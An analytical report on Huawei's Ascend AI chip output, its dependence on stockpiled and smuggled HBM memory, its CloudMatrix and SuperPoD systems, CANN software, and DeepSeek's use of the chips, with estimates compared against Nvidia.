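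## The memory shortage and Huawei's total output

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, was designed in China but made largely from foreign parts. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart several samples and found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. By then US rules barred Huawei from buying either, so it was using stockpiled parts. Its output now depends on how much of that stockpile is left and how fast Chinese suppliers can replace it, and the memory has proved harder to replace than the dies.

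### Stocks of dies and memory

According to TechSpot, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which gave TSMC Huawei's design. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 2.9 million dies. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND gives nearly the same number in the South China Morning Post. Officials quoted in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* put the number at more than two million.

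Each 910C needs two of these dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million chips. According to CSIS, packaging ruins about a quarter of the chips, which leaves about 1.1 million. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

Huawei built up its stock of memory more openly. The US government announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December, but the plan had leaked to the press in August. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the deadline. According to Patel and colleagues, 11.4 million of these came directly from Samsung, including 7 million in the last month. A 910C uses eight stacks of 16 GB, so 13 million stacks could supply about 1.6 million chips. The 7 million from the last month could supply 875,000, about as many as Huawei made in 2025.

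Patel and colleagues thought this memory would be gone by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks it lasted into 2026, on the assumption that Huawei got 80 per cent of it:

acquired: 13 million × 0.8 × 16 GB = 166 million GB

used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) / 0.8 = 122 million GB

The second line covers 300,000 of the older 910B chips and 610,000 910Cs. Dividing by 0.8 accounts for the memory lost when packaging fails. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs after the same packaging losses.

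This remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to the assumptions. Huawei had memory for only 150,000 more chips if it got 70 per cent of the stacks, but enough for 410,000 if it got 90 per cent.

### Why HBM is hard to make

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches the through-silicon vias and fills them with copper. It then glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres (thinner than most human hair) and cuts it into dies. Finally, it stacks eight or twelve dies and joins them with tiny solder bumps. One cracked die or bad joint can ruin the whole stack. If every layer has the same chance of success,

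yield of the stack = (yield of one layer)^(number of layers)

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, gets usable HBM3E from 20 to 30 per cent of its production, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Suppose those figures are for eight-layer stacks and that all the losses come from the layers. Then about 84 per cent of CXMT's layers succeed, compared with 96 per cent of SK Hynix's. With twelve layers, CXMT's yield would fall from 25 per cent, the middle of its range, to 12.5 per cent, while SK Hynix's would fall from 70 to 59 per cent. The lower yield of taller stacks is probably why Huawei offers a version of the Ascend 950DT with 96 GB. Epoch AI thinks this version has four eight-layer stacks, which CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce than the twelve-layer stacks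 of the 144 GB version.

CXMT is much stronger in ordinary DRAM than in HBM. It had 10 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron shared nearly all HBM revenue.

Equipment is part of CXMT's problem because the export controls on tools for through-silicon vias also affect HBM. The controls don't cover etchers from Japan's Tokyo Electron. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List. It still wasn't on the list in September 2025. Patel and colleagues consider the restricted bonding machines less important, since older models can do the same work more slowly.

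The recent generations of HBM are HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, a trial stage before a process is fully proven, and says mass production could follow in 2027. By late October, CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned to begin limited production within two months.

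One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. Samsung was already expanding its sales of HBM4 in July, so CXMT is nominally one generation behind but about two behind in performance.

CXMT's memory will also probably cost more than foreign HBM3E. A chip designer that could buy from SK Hynix would have little reason to choose CXMT. The export controls give CXMT customers while it is still learning, much as they do for Chinese lithography firms.

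Those customers are now short of memory. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent in September 2026 as memory became more expensive. Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

### An estimate of Huawei's production in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 5.9 million in 2026. For Huawei, Epoch AI estimated how much memory each source could supply and matched that memory to the chips that can use it. The stockpiled HBM2E memory, for example, suits the 910C but is too slow for the 950DT.

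The calculation for Chinese HBM starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT processes. CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and this should reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that the smaller firm XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. In the calculation, Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent by 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it.

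It takes about five months to turn a wafer into a finished AI chip, so wafers that CXMT starts after July 2026 add nothing to that year's output. This delay and the gradual build-up over the year cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what 30,000 wafers a month would yield.

In H100e, using FP8 speeds for the 950 and FP16 speeds for the 910C, the chips rate as follows:

Ascend 950: 1,000 / 1,979 = 0.51

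Ascend 910C: 780 / 989 = 0.79

Multiplying by the number of chips gives Huawei's total.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

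Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to about 23 million H100e. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and its chips average 0.59 H100e each, against 3.9 for Nvidia's. Huawei's total output is therefore about 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, a 26-fold gap that Somala and Bye round to 25. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, its share would be 6 per cent.

Chips with foreign memory make up 43 per cent of Huawei's computing power in the table. Most of that comes from the stockpile, which Huawei can't replenish legally.

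### How firm the inputs are

Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate are 950PRs, and the number of 950PRs comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in total, which supports the estimate, but both figures depend on Huawei carrying out its plans.

The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks optimistic. CXMT would have had to start making their memory by about July, but in late October it was only preparing for limited production of HBM3E. The 950DT also needs fast memory, since each of its four stacks has to supply 1 TB/s, as much as each of the eight stacks in Nvidia's B300. However, CXMT may have been making suitable HBM3 earlier in the year. If none of these 240,000 chips appeared in 2026, Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's.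 CXMT's yield therefore has little effect on the 2026 total but a large one on output in later years.

The amount of smuggled HBM is the least certain input, and Epoch AI calls its figure highly speculative. It looked at two Samsung distributors whose revenue had jumped, assumed the excess came from HBM bound for China, and converted the money into memory at $15 per GB. That would be enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026. The 2025 memory let Huawei save an equal amount of its stockpile, which is why the table has 430,000 910Cs rather than 280,000.

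The assumed price may be too low. Reuters' sources say that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. At $45 per GB, the same money would buy a third as much memory, enough for about 77,000 chips instead of 230,000. Huawei's output would then be 3.4 per cent of Nvidia's. However, smuggling through anyone other than the two distributors would add to the total. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that the flow they had traced through those distributors had stopped, but that there could be other flows.

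### Chinese memory only, and much more smuggling

To estimate what Huawei could make without foreign HBM, Epoch AI counts only the chips with HBM from CXMT and XMC. In 2026 those are the 240,000 950DTs, equal to about half a per cent of Nvidia's output. By 2028 Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million, so Huawei's output would still be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would produce more than twenty times as much as Huawei.

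This scenario somewhat understates what Huawei can produce with Chinese parts, because it leaves out the 950PR. Adding the 750,000 950PR chips raises the 2026 total to 500,000 H100e, or 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI sees no sign of more chips with ordinary memory in Huawei's roadmap. But the 960PR might be one, since it has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth.

Epoch AI also considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB, which implies about 2.7 billion GB, thirteen times what Chinese firms stockpiled in 2024. Epoch AI thinks this is implausible and includes it to show that even extreme smuggling wouldn't close the gap.

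### From a memory problem to a chip problem

Total computing power can also be calculated as usable memory multiplied by the computing power a designer attaches to each gigabyte. Epoch AI uses this formula to separate the causes of the gap in the scenario with only Chinese HBM. The table gives Nvidia's figures as multiples of Huawei's.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7 | 9 |
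| Total computing power | about 200 | about 100 |
| Bandwidth per GB | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

In 2026 Nvidia's advantage comes mostly from its larger supply of memory. CXMT then makes more HBM with better yields, and Nvidia's lead in memory supply shrinks to a factor of 11. But Nvidia also moves to Rubin Ultra, which does far more arithmetic per gigabyte than Huawei's chips. By 2028 Nvidia's leads in memory supply and in arithmetic per gigabyte are about equally large. Doubling the supply of Chinese HBM would still double Huawei's output, but leave a fiftyfold gap.

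The 2028 figures depend on how much memory Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, while reports range from 192 GB to 1 TB. If Nvidia chose 1 TB, the same supply of HBM would supply only a quarter as many chips, and the gap would shrink from 100 times to about 25 times. Recent reports suggest Nvidia will use less memory, which would widen the gap. Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC.

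Epoch AI also makes a much rougher calculation for 2030, using deliberately generous assumptions. It assumes that Chinese firms will process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and devote 30 per cent of them to HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

### Rival estimates

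Estimates of Huawei's production for 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, all Chinese AI chips | 200,000 | none |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 | none |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM only |
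| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The Commerce Department's figure, published in June 2025, is hard to reconcile with Huawei's stockpiles. By CSIS's figures, Huawei had enough TSMC dies for about 750,000 working 910Cs and at least a year's supply of HBM. The department may have counted only chips with SMIC dies, or Huawei may have used its stockpiles more slowly than others think. Patel and colleagues call a reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

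McGuire describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as twice the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire's "high" case for 2025 is close to what SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI consider most likely. McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but the closest figure in the September analysis is a forecast for 2026. Neither point changes the conclusion, since even in the high case Huawei produces only 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4 per cent as much in 2026.

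SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI agree almost exactly on 2025, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates, because Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis and uses the same count of 13 million stacks. For 2026, Patel and colleagues' forecast for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. They seem to disagree on overall production, which Patel and colleagues expected to fall if smuggling stopped. The difference comes from the leftover stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR. Patel and colleagues knew that Huawei could use slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei made it useful by reserving it for prefill.

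### Counting bandwidth, and counting other companies

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. If Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts the total bandwidth of its chips at 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. Applying the same method to all 1.5 million chips of 2026, by dividing each chip's bandwidth by the H100's 3.35 TB/s and summing the results, gives about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, or between 5 and 6 per cent of Nvidia's total. Bandwidth is the better measure for a company that mainly needs decode, but Nvidia's total is still almost twenty times Huawei's.

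China has other AI chip designers, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of the country's AI computing power. On that basis, China would produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, almost 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. A fair comparison between countries should also include Google, AMD and Amazon. Together with Nvidia, they took more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM in 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to take 52 per cent in 2026. If that combined share holds and the other three get as much computing power from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, the four companies will produce about 40 million H100e in 2026, and China's output would be just under 3 per cent of that.

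Chinese companies will nevertheless dominate their home market. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that both firms should gain a larger share of Chinese AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* also expect these two to benefit most. These forecasts are compatible with a severe shortage, because the exit of Nvidia and AMD alone can give Chinese firms 90 per cent of the market, even if customers get far fewer chips than they want.

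### The effect of the memory controls

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every available logic die. That would be about 4 million H100e, 4.5 times Epoch AI's estimate and a sixth of Nvidia's output. The figure is probably too high, because SMIC's advanced wafers are also used for phones and other companies' chips. But the supply of logic dies seems large enough for a big increase. CSIS calculated that 50,000 wafers a month, SMIC's target for the end of 2025, could yield enough dies for 400,000 910Cs a month, even if only a fifth of the dies worked.

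The Chinese government apparently also sees memory as the more urgent problem. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025, China asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

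## Huawei's CloudMatrix and SuperPoD systems, and the software that runs them

Large language models run on many chips at once, so the speed of the whole system matters more to a customer than the speed of one chip. Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by joining more of them into a single machine. This can raise the share of their computing power that customers get to use, because the chips spend less time waiting for data from each other. But it doesn't increase the total computing power Huawei produces in a year, and each machine uses more of the scarce memory.

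### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's rack

A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by the fastest links, so they work almost as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 is a single rack of 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 12 racks, with switches in four more. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed for up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for how fast each chip can send data. The companies often advertise figures twice as high because they count both sending and receiving.

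| System | Chips | Link speed per chip (TB/s) | Cabling | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Optical between racks | now |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | Optical | due late 2026 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | Optical | due 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | Copper | now |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Copper | due second half of 2026 |
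| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 | Copper and optical | due 2028 |

Copper cables are cheap and reliable, but they carry high-speed signals only a few metres. Huawei's systems span many racks, so they need optical links, which have a module at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. These modules take up space, use power and add more parts that can fail.

Tan (2025), in *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*, a Huawei presentation, gives a peak of 300 PFLOPS for CloudMatrix and 180 for the NVL72, which correspond to the chips' 16-bit speeds. CloudMatrix also has about twice the total memory bandwidth, 1,229 TB/s against 576. It needs more than five times as many chips to get there, and they use a lot of electricity. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list a maximum power of 700 W for the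 910C and 1,200 W for the B300. Counting only the AI chips,

CloudMatrix 384: 300,000 TFLOPS / (384 × 700 W) = 1.1 TFLOPS per watt

NVL72 with B300s: 180,000 TFLOPS / (72 × 1,200 W) = 2.1 TFLOPS per watt

Nvidia's rack thus does nearly twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as CloudMatrix. The true difference is probably larger, because CloudMatrix also powers many more switches and optical modules.

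Nvidia's advantage grows when models use 4-bit numbers. The 910C lacks FP8 and FP4, but it can process 8-bit integers (INT8) about twice as fast as FP16, which gives CloudMatrix roughly 580 quadrillion operations per second. The B300 rack reaches 324 quadrillion in FP8 and 972 quadrillion in FP4. For a model that works well in 4 bits, the rack is about 1.7 times as fast as CloudMatrix and does five times as much work per watt.

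The Atlas 950 SuperPoD would reach about 8,200 PFLOPS in FP8, roughly the same as six or seven Rubin racks, which together contain fewer than 500 chips. Huawei can't build many SuperPoDs, because Epoch AI expects only 320,000 950DT chips in 2026, enough for 39 systems if the SuperPoD uses that chip.

### Full-speed and hierarchical networks

The NVL72 and CloudMatrix both have non-blocking networks, in which every chip can send data at full speed at the same time, no matter which other chip receives it. One test is whether the network can carry all the traffic when every chip in one half of the system sends data at full speed to a partner in the other half. In the NVL72, 36 chips would send 0.9 TB/s each, or 32 TB/s in total, and the network can carry all of it.

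*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei connects 384 chips. Each server holds eight Ascends and seven switch chips. Each switch chip connects to 16 larger switches in the communication racks, and each of those has 48 ports, one for every server. The links leaving a server can carry as much data as the links inside it. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent lower than within one, and the extra delay is under a microsecond.

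The network requires 336 switch chips in the servers and 112 in the communication racks, more than one for every Ascend chip. The design cannot connect more than 384 Ascends because the larger switches have no spare ports. To connect thousands without bottlenecks, Huawei would need bigger switches or a third layer of switches, and the cost would rise steeply.

Huawei therefore connects the SuperPoD's chips in a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in the full system. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested. If a chip sent data equally to all the others, 87.5 per cent of it would leave its group of 1,024. The SuperPoD's 1 TB/s is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network, but a distant chip may receive it much more slowly. Huawei hasn't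 published how much data can pass between the two halves of the system at once, so outsiders can't tell how severe the bottleneck is.

Nvidia's connections also slow down beyond a single rack, because traffic between racks uses a separate network at 0.1 TB/s per chip, a ninth of the speed within a rack. The fair comparison for an 8,192-chip SuperPoD is 114 Nvidia racks joined by this slower network, and the SuperPoD's shared links may well be faster. Google also builds large domains with uneven distances between chips, joining 9,216 of its TPU v7 chips in one.

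A bigger domain is harder to keep running. If each chip, with its links, failed once in five years, a 72-chip rack would have a failure about every 25 days, while a SuperPoD would have four or five a day. The SuperPoD's software would have to work around these failures without stopping the whole job.

### What a mixture-of-experts model needs

Huawei's approach best suits mixture-of-experts models, which now include most leading Chinese models. Such a model splits most of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's R1, for example, selects eight of 256 experts in each of these layers, and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token.

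Zuo and colleagues spread R1 over 160 Ascend 910Cs, which have 320 logic dies, and put one expert on each die, with some experts copied on several dies. For every token, a small routing step picks the experts. The die that holds the token sends it to the dies with those experts, which process it and send the results back. This exchange repeats in the next layer. Because each die holds only one expert per layer, it has fewer parameters to read and more memory left for users' conversations, but the dies must constantly send data to each other.

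*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, calculates that a chip needs at least 1 GB/s of link speed for every 6.1 TFLOPS of arithmetic to send and receive tokens without slowing its computation. The table applies this rule to each chip's peak 8-bit speed.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Link speed needed (GB/s) | Link speed in its domain (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 1.5 | 240 | 400 |
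| Ascend 950 | 1.0 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 | 730 | 900 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 2,850 | 1,800 |

The Ascend 950 needs only a sixth of its nominal link speed, so the SuperPoD's network could keep up with the chip even if congestion took away most of the rest. The B300 has enough bandwidth inside its rack but far too little outside it, which is why Nvidia's customers try to keep all the experts within 72 chips. Huawei has this margin partly because its chip computes more slowly and so needs less data per second. The rule also assumes large batches of tokens. With few users, the delay of each message matters more than the bandwidth, and messages across the SuperPoD pass through more switches, which adds delay.

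Other ways of dividing a model suit a small non-blocking domain better. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each multiplication and must combine their partial results before any can continue. The slowest link holds up the whole group, so engineers keep these groups small and close together. In data parallelism, which is common in training, each group of chips processes different text, and the groups exchange only their corrections to the model at the end of each step, which works over slower links. A SuperPoD can run all three at once, as long as its software puts the heaviest traffic on the shortest connections.

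### Measured speeds in serving models

Zuo and colleagues at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow measured R1's speed on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They compared this with published results for Nvidia's H100 and for the H800, the version of the H100 made for China. SGLang is an open-source program for serving models.

| System | Prefill (tokens per second per chip) | Decode (tokens per second per chip) |
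|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on H800, in daily service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| DeepSeek on H800, test run | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| SGLang on H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Huawei on CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |

The 910C reached about 90 per cent of the H100's speed in both stages, much better than the 60 per cent that DeepSeek reportedly found when it tested the chip. The result shows what Huawei's own engineers can achieve when they tune the software for one model. After conversion to INT8, R1's scores on 16 benchmarks stayed within about two points of those from DeepSeek's own service.

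Zuo and colleagues instead emphasise that CloudMatrix produces more tokens per TFLOPS than the Nvidia systems. This measure favours CloudMatrix in decode, because decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth. For each TB/s of bandwidth, the 910C produces 607 tokens per second and the H100 produces 648, so Huawei's advantage disappears. The headline prefill speed of 6,688 tokens per second is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across the model's experts.

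CloudMatrix's network performed well. Operators often split users' requests into two batches, so that the chips compute one while they exchange data for the other. SGLang's developers reported that this raised decode throughput by 35 per cent on H100s. On CloudMatrix the gain was only 6 to 9 per cent, because the chips already spent little time waiting for the network. CloudMatrix did less well when users wanted fast answers. Each chip's output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second when the limit was tightened from 50 milliseconds per token to 15.

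### Measured results in training

The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak computing capacity that goes into the model's own calculations. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a report by Huawei's Pangu team, describes training a model of 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The team reached an MFU of 30.0 per cent, up from 18.9 per cent in an earlier set-up with 4,000 chips, and each chip processed about 60 per cent more tokens per second.

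Part of the gain came from software that handled traffic between servers separately from traffic within them, and moved data while the chips were computing. The team had also simulated about 10,000 possible model designs to find one that suited the chip. It picked one with wide layers, which give an Ascend more arithmetic to do for each byte it moves. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that a smaller model's MFU rose by 35 per cent in relative terms with similar improvements. Huawei made all these measurements itself. Its disclosed training runs used only several thousand chips, according to Blablová and Rahman, while the largest Western runs used hundreds of thousands.

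In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, as James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) appears to be the technical paper on this work. Post-training refines a finished model and needs far less computing than pre-training, in which the model first learns from trillions of tokens. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and learned from 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter and token, the standard estimate, its pre-training took

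6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

At an MFU of 30 per cent, 1,000 910Cs would need about 16 months for this. The Shenzhen project shows that Ascends can hold and update a very large model, but not that they can pre-train one in a reasonable time. Feng (2026) similarly writes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips run models well but struggle with training.

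### CANN and CUDA

Programmers usually write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch, and a layer of software below it turns each step into kernels, small programs that run on the chip. Nvidia's layer is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN. Both have a driver that controls the hardware, a runtime that schedules the work and manages memory, and libraries of ready-made kernels. The quality of this software can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which one program for serving models got 1,920 tokens per second from each chip in an Nvidia rack, and another got 9,228 from the same hardware.

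CUDA is about 12 years older than CANN. Zuo and colleagues describe moving existing programs to CANN as almost effortless, but Blablová and Rahman report that developers find it poorly documented and prone to crashes. Huawei has had to send engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to help move their programs. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, reports that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, supports Ascend through a separate plug-in that rewrites large parts of vLLM. The plug-in offers only some of the features that Nvidia users have, and which ones depends on the version.

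The Ascend 950's new SIMT circuits remove one obstacle to porting CUDA programs. Earlier Ascends used SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which each instruction applies to a whole row of numbers. SIMD uses silicon efficiently, but the programmer has to arrange the data in rows first. With SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), the programmer writes the steps for one number, and the chip runs thousands of copies, even if some take a different branch or fetch data from scattered addresses. A CUDA program still won't run on the 950 unchanged, because it also relies on Nvidia's compiler and libraries, but the programmer can keep the program's structure.

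The best-known failure on Ascend came in 2025, before the 950, when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on the chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI reports that they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei had already trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model slightly larger than DeepSeek's R1, on its own chips, so the hardware could handle such a run, at least for engineers who knew it intimately and had designed the model around it. This suggests that software caused much of DeepSeek's trouble, though unreliable chips or links may also have contributed.

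### The chips behind DeepSeek's current models

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips. The announcement, reprinted in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), says that Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips already handle large-scale user traffic. Prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, and the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 138 tokens per second.

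DeepSeek took these measurements itself over two hours, and most of the input was already in its cache, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The cache explains much of the short wait. If V4.1 Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, as V4 Flash does, a single 950DT would need at least 2.5 seconds to process 98,000 new tokens. But the output speed is good, and the measurements come from use by paying customers, whereas Huawei's 2025 results came from a test.

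DeepSeek also says that each card earns 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, which Chu (2026) converts to $17.60 in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. At that rate, a card would earn back $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes, in about seven weeks of constant use, before electricity and all other costs, so a chip far behind Nvidia's best can apparently still be worth running.

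The same code supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek probably serves its models on both.

It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the method for overlapping communication and arithmetic worked on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and made typical serving work 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. But DeepSeek released the CUDA version of that code and checked its other kernels against handwritten CUDA ones, which suggests that Nvidia's platform was still its reference. Fortune (2026) writes that DeepSeek said it had used Ascends to train V4. Quartz (2026) reports that Huawei confirmed a role for its chips, but that the split between Huawei and Nvidia is unknown. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips. One guess that fits all these accounts is that DeepSeek did most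 of the pre-training on Nvidia's chips and some of the later work on Huawei's.

### Whether use will improve the software

Much of CUDA's quality comes from its users. AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and report what goes wrong, and Nvidia fixes the software and adapts its next chip. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei. They are short of computing power, which gives them good reason to optimise their code. They also often publish it, so other Ascend users benefit. Huawei has made many parts of CANN open-source to encourage this.

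When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, several Chinese chips could run it on the first day, which TrendForce says only Nvidia's had managed before. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei the model several weeks early but hadn't done the same for American chipmakers. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cites two people who say that DeepSeek now also influences the design of Huawei's future chips. Smaller companies can build on DeepSeek's published code instead of adapting their models to Huawei's Ascend chips from scratch.

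Epoch AI's assessment, however, is that Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, and that CANN remains years behind CUDA. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for serving models and keep their Nvidia chips for training. An earlier study by Blablová and Rahman found that, of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware, though this partly reflects how few Ascends were available.

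Because of this division of labour, Huawei gets plenty of feedback for improving how CANN serves models, and serving on Ascends has progressed from the 2025 tests to DeepSeek's live service. Huawei gets much less feedback on its training software as long as the most demanding training runs stay on Nvidia's chips. Export controls help Huawei by pushing more of those runs onto Ascends, but they also limit how many Ascends are available for training.

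DeepSeek's plan to train V5 on Ascends may lead to the first serious test of CANN in training. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to a STAR Market Daily report, and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) adds that the 950 would be the main training chip. Pre-training V5 entirely on Ascends would show that CANN can now support the work it could not support for R2. If DeepSeek moves the hardest part back to Nvidia again, that would mean better serving software had done little for training.

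## China's lead in semiconductor patent filings

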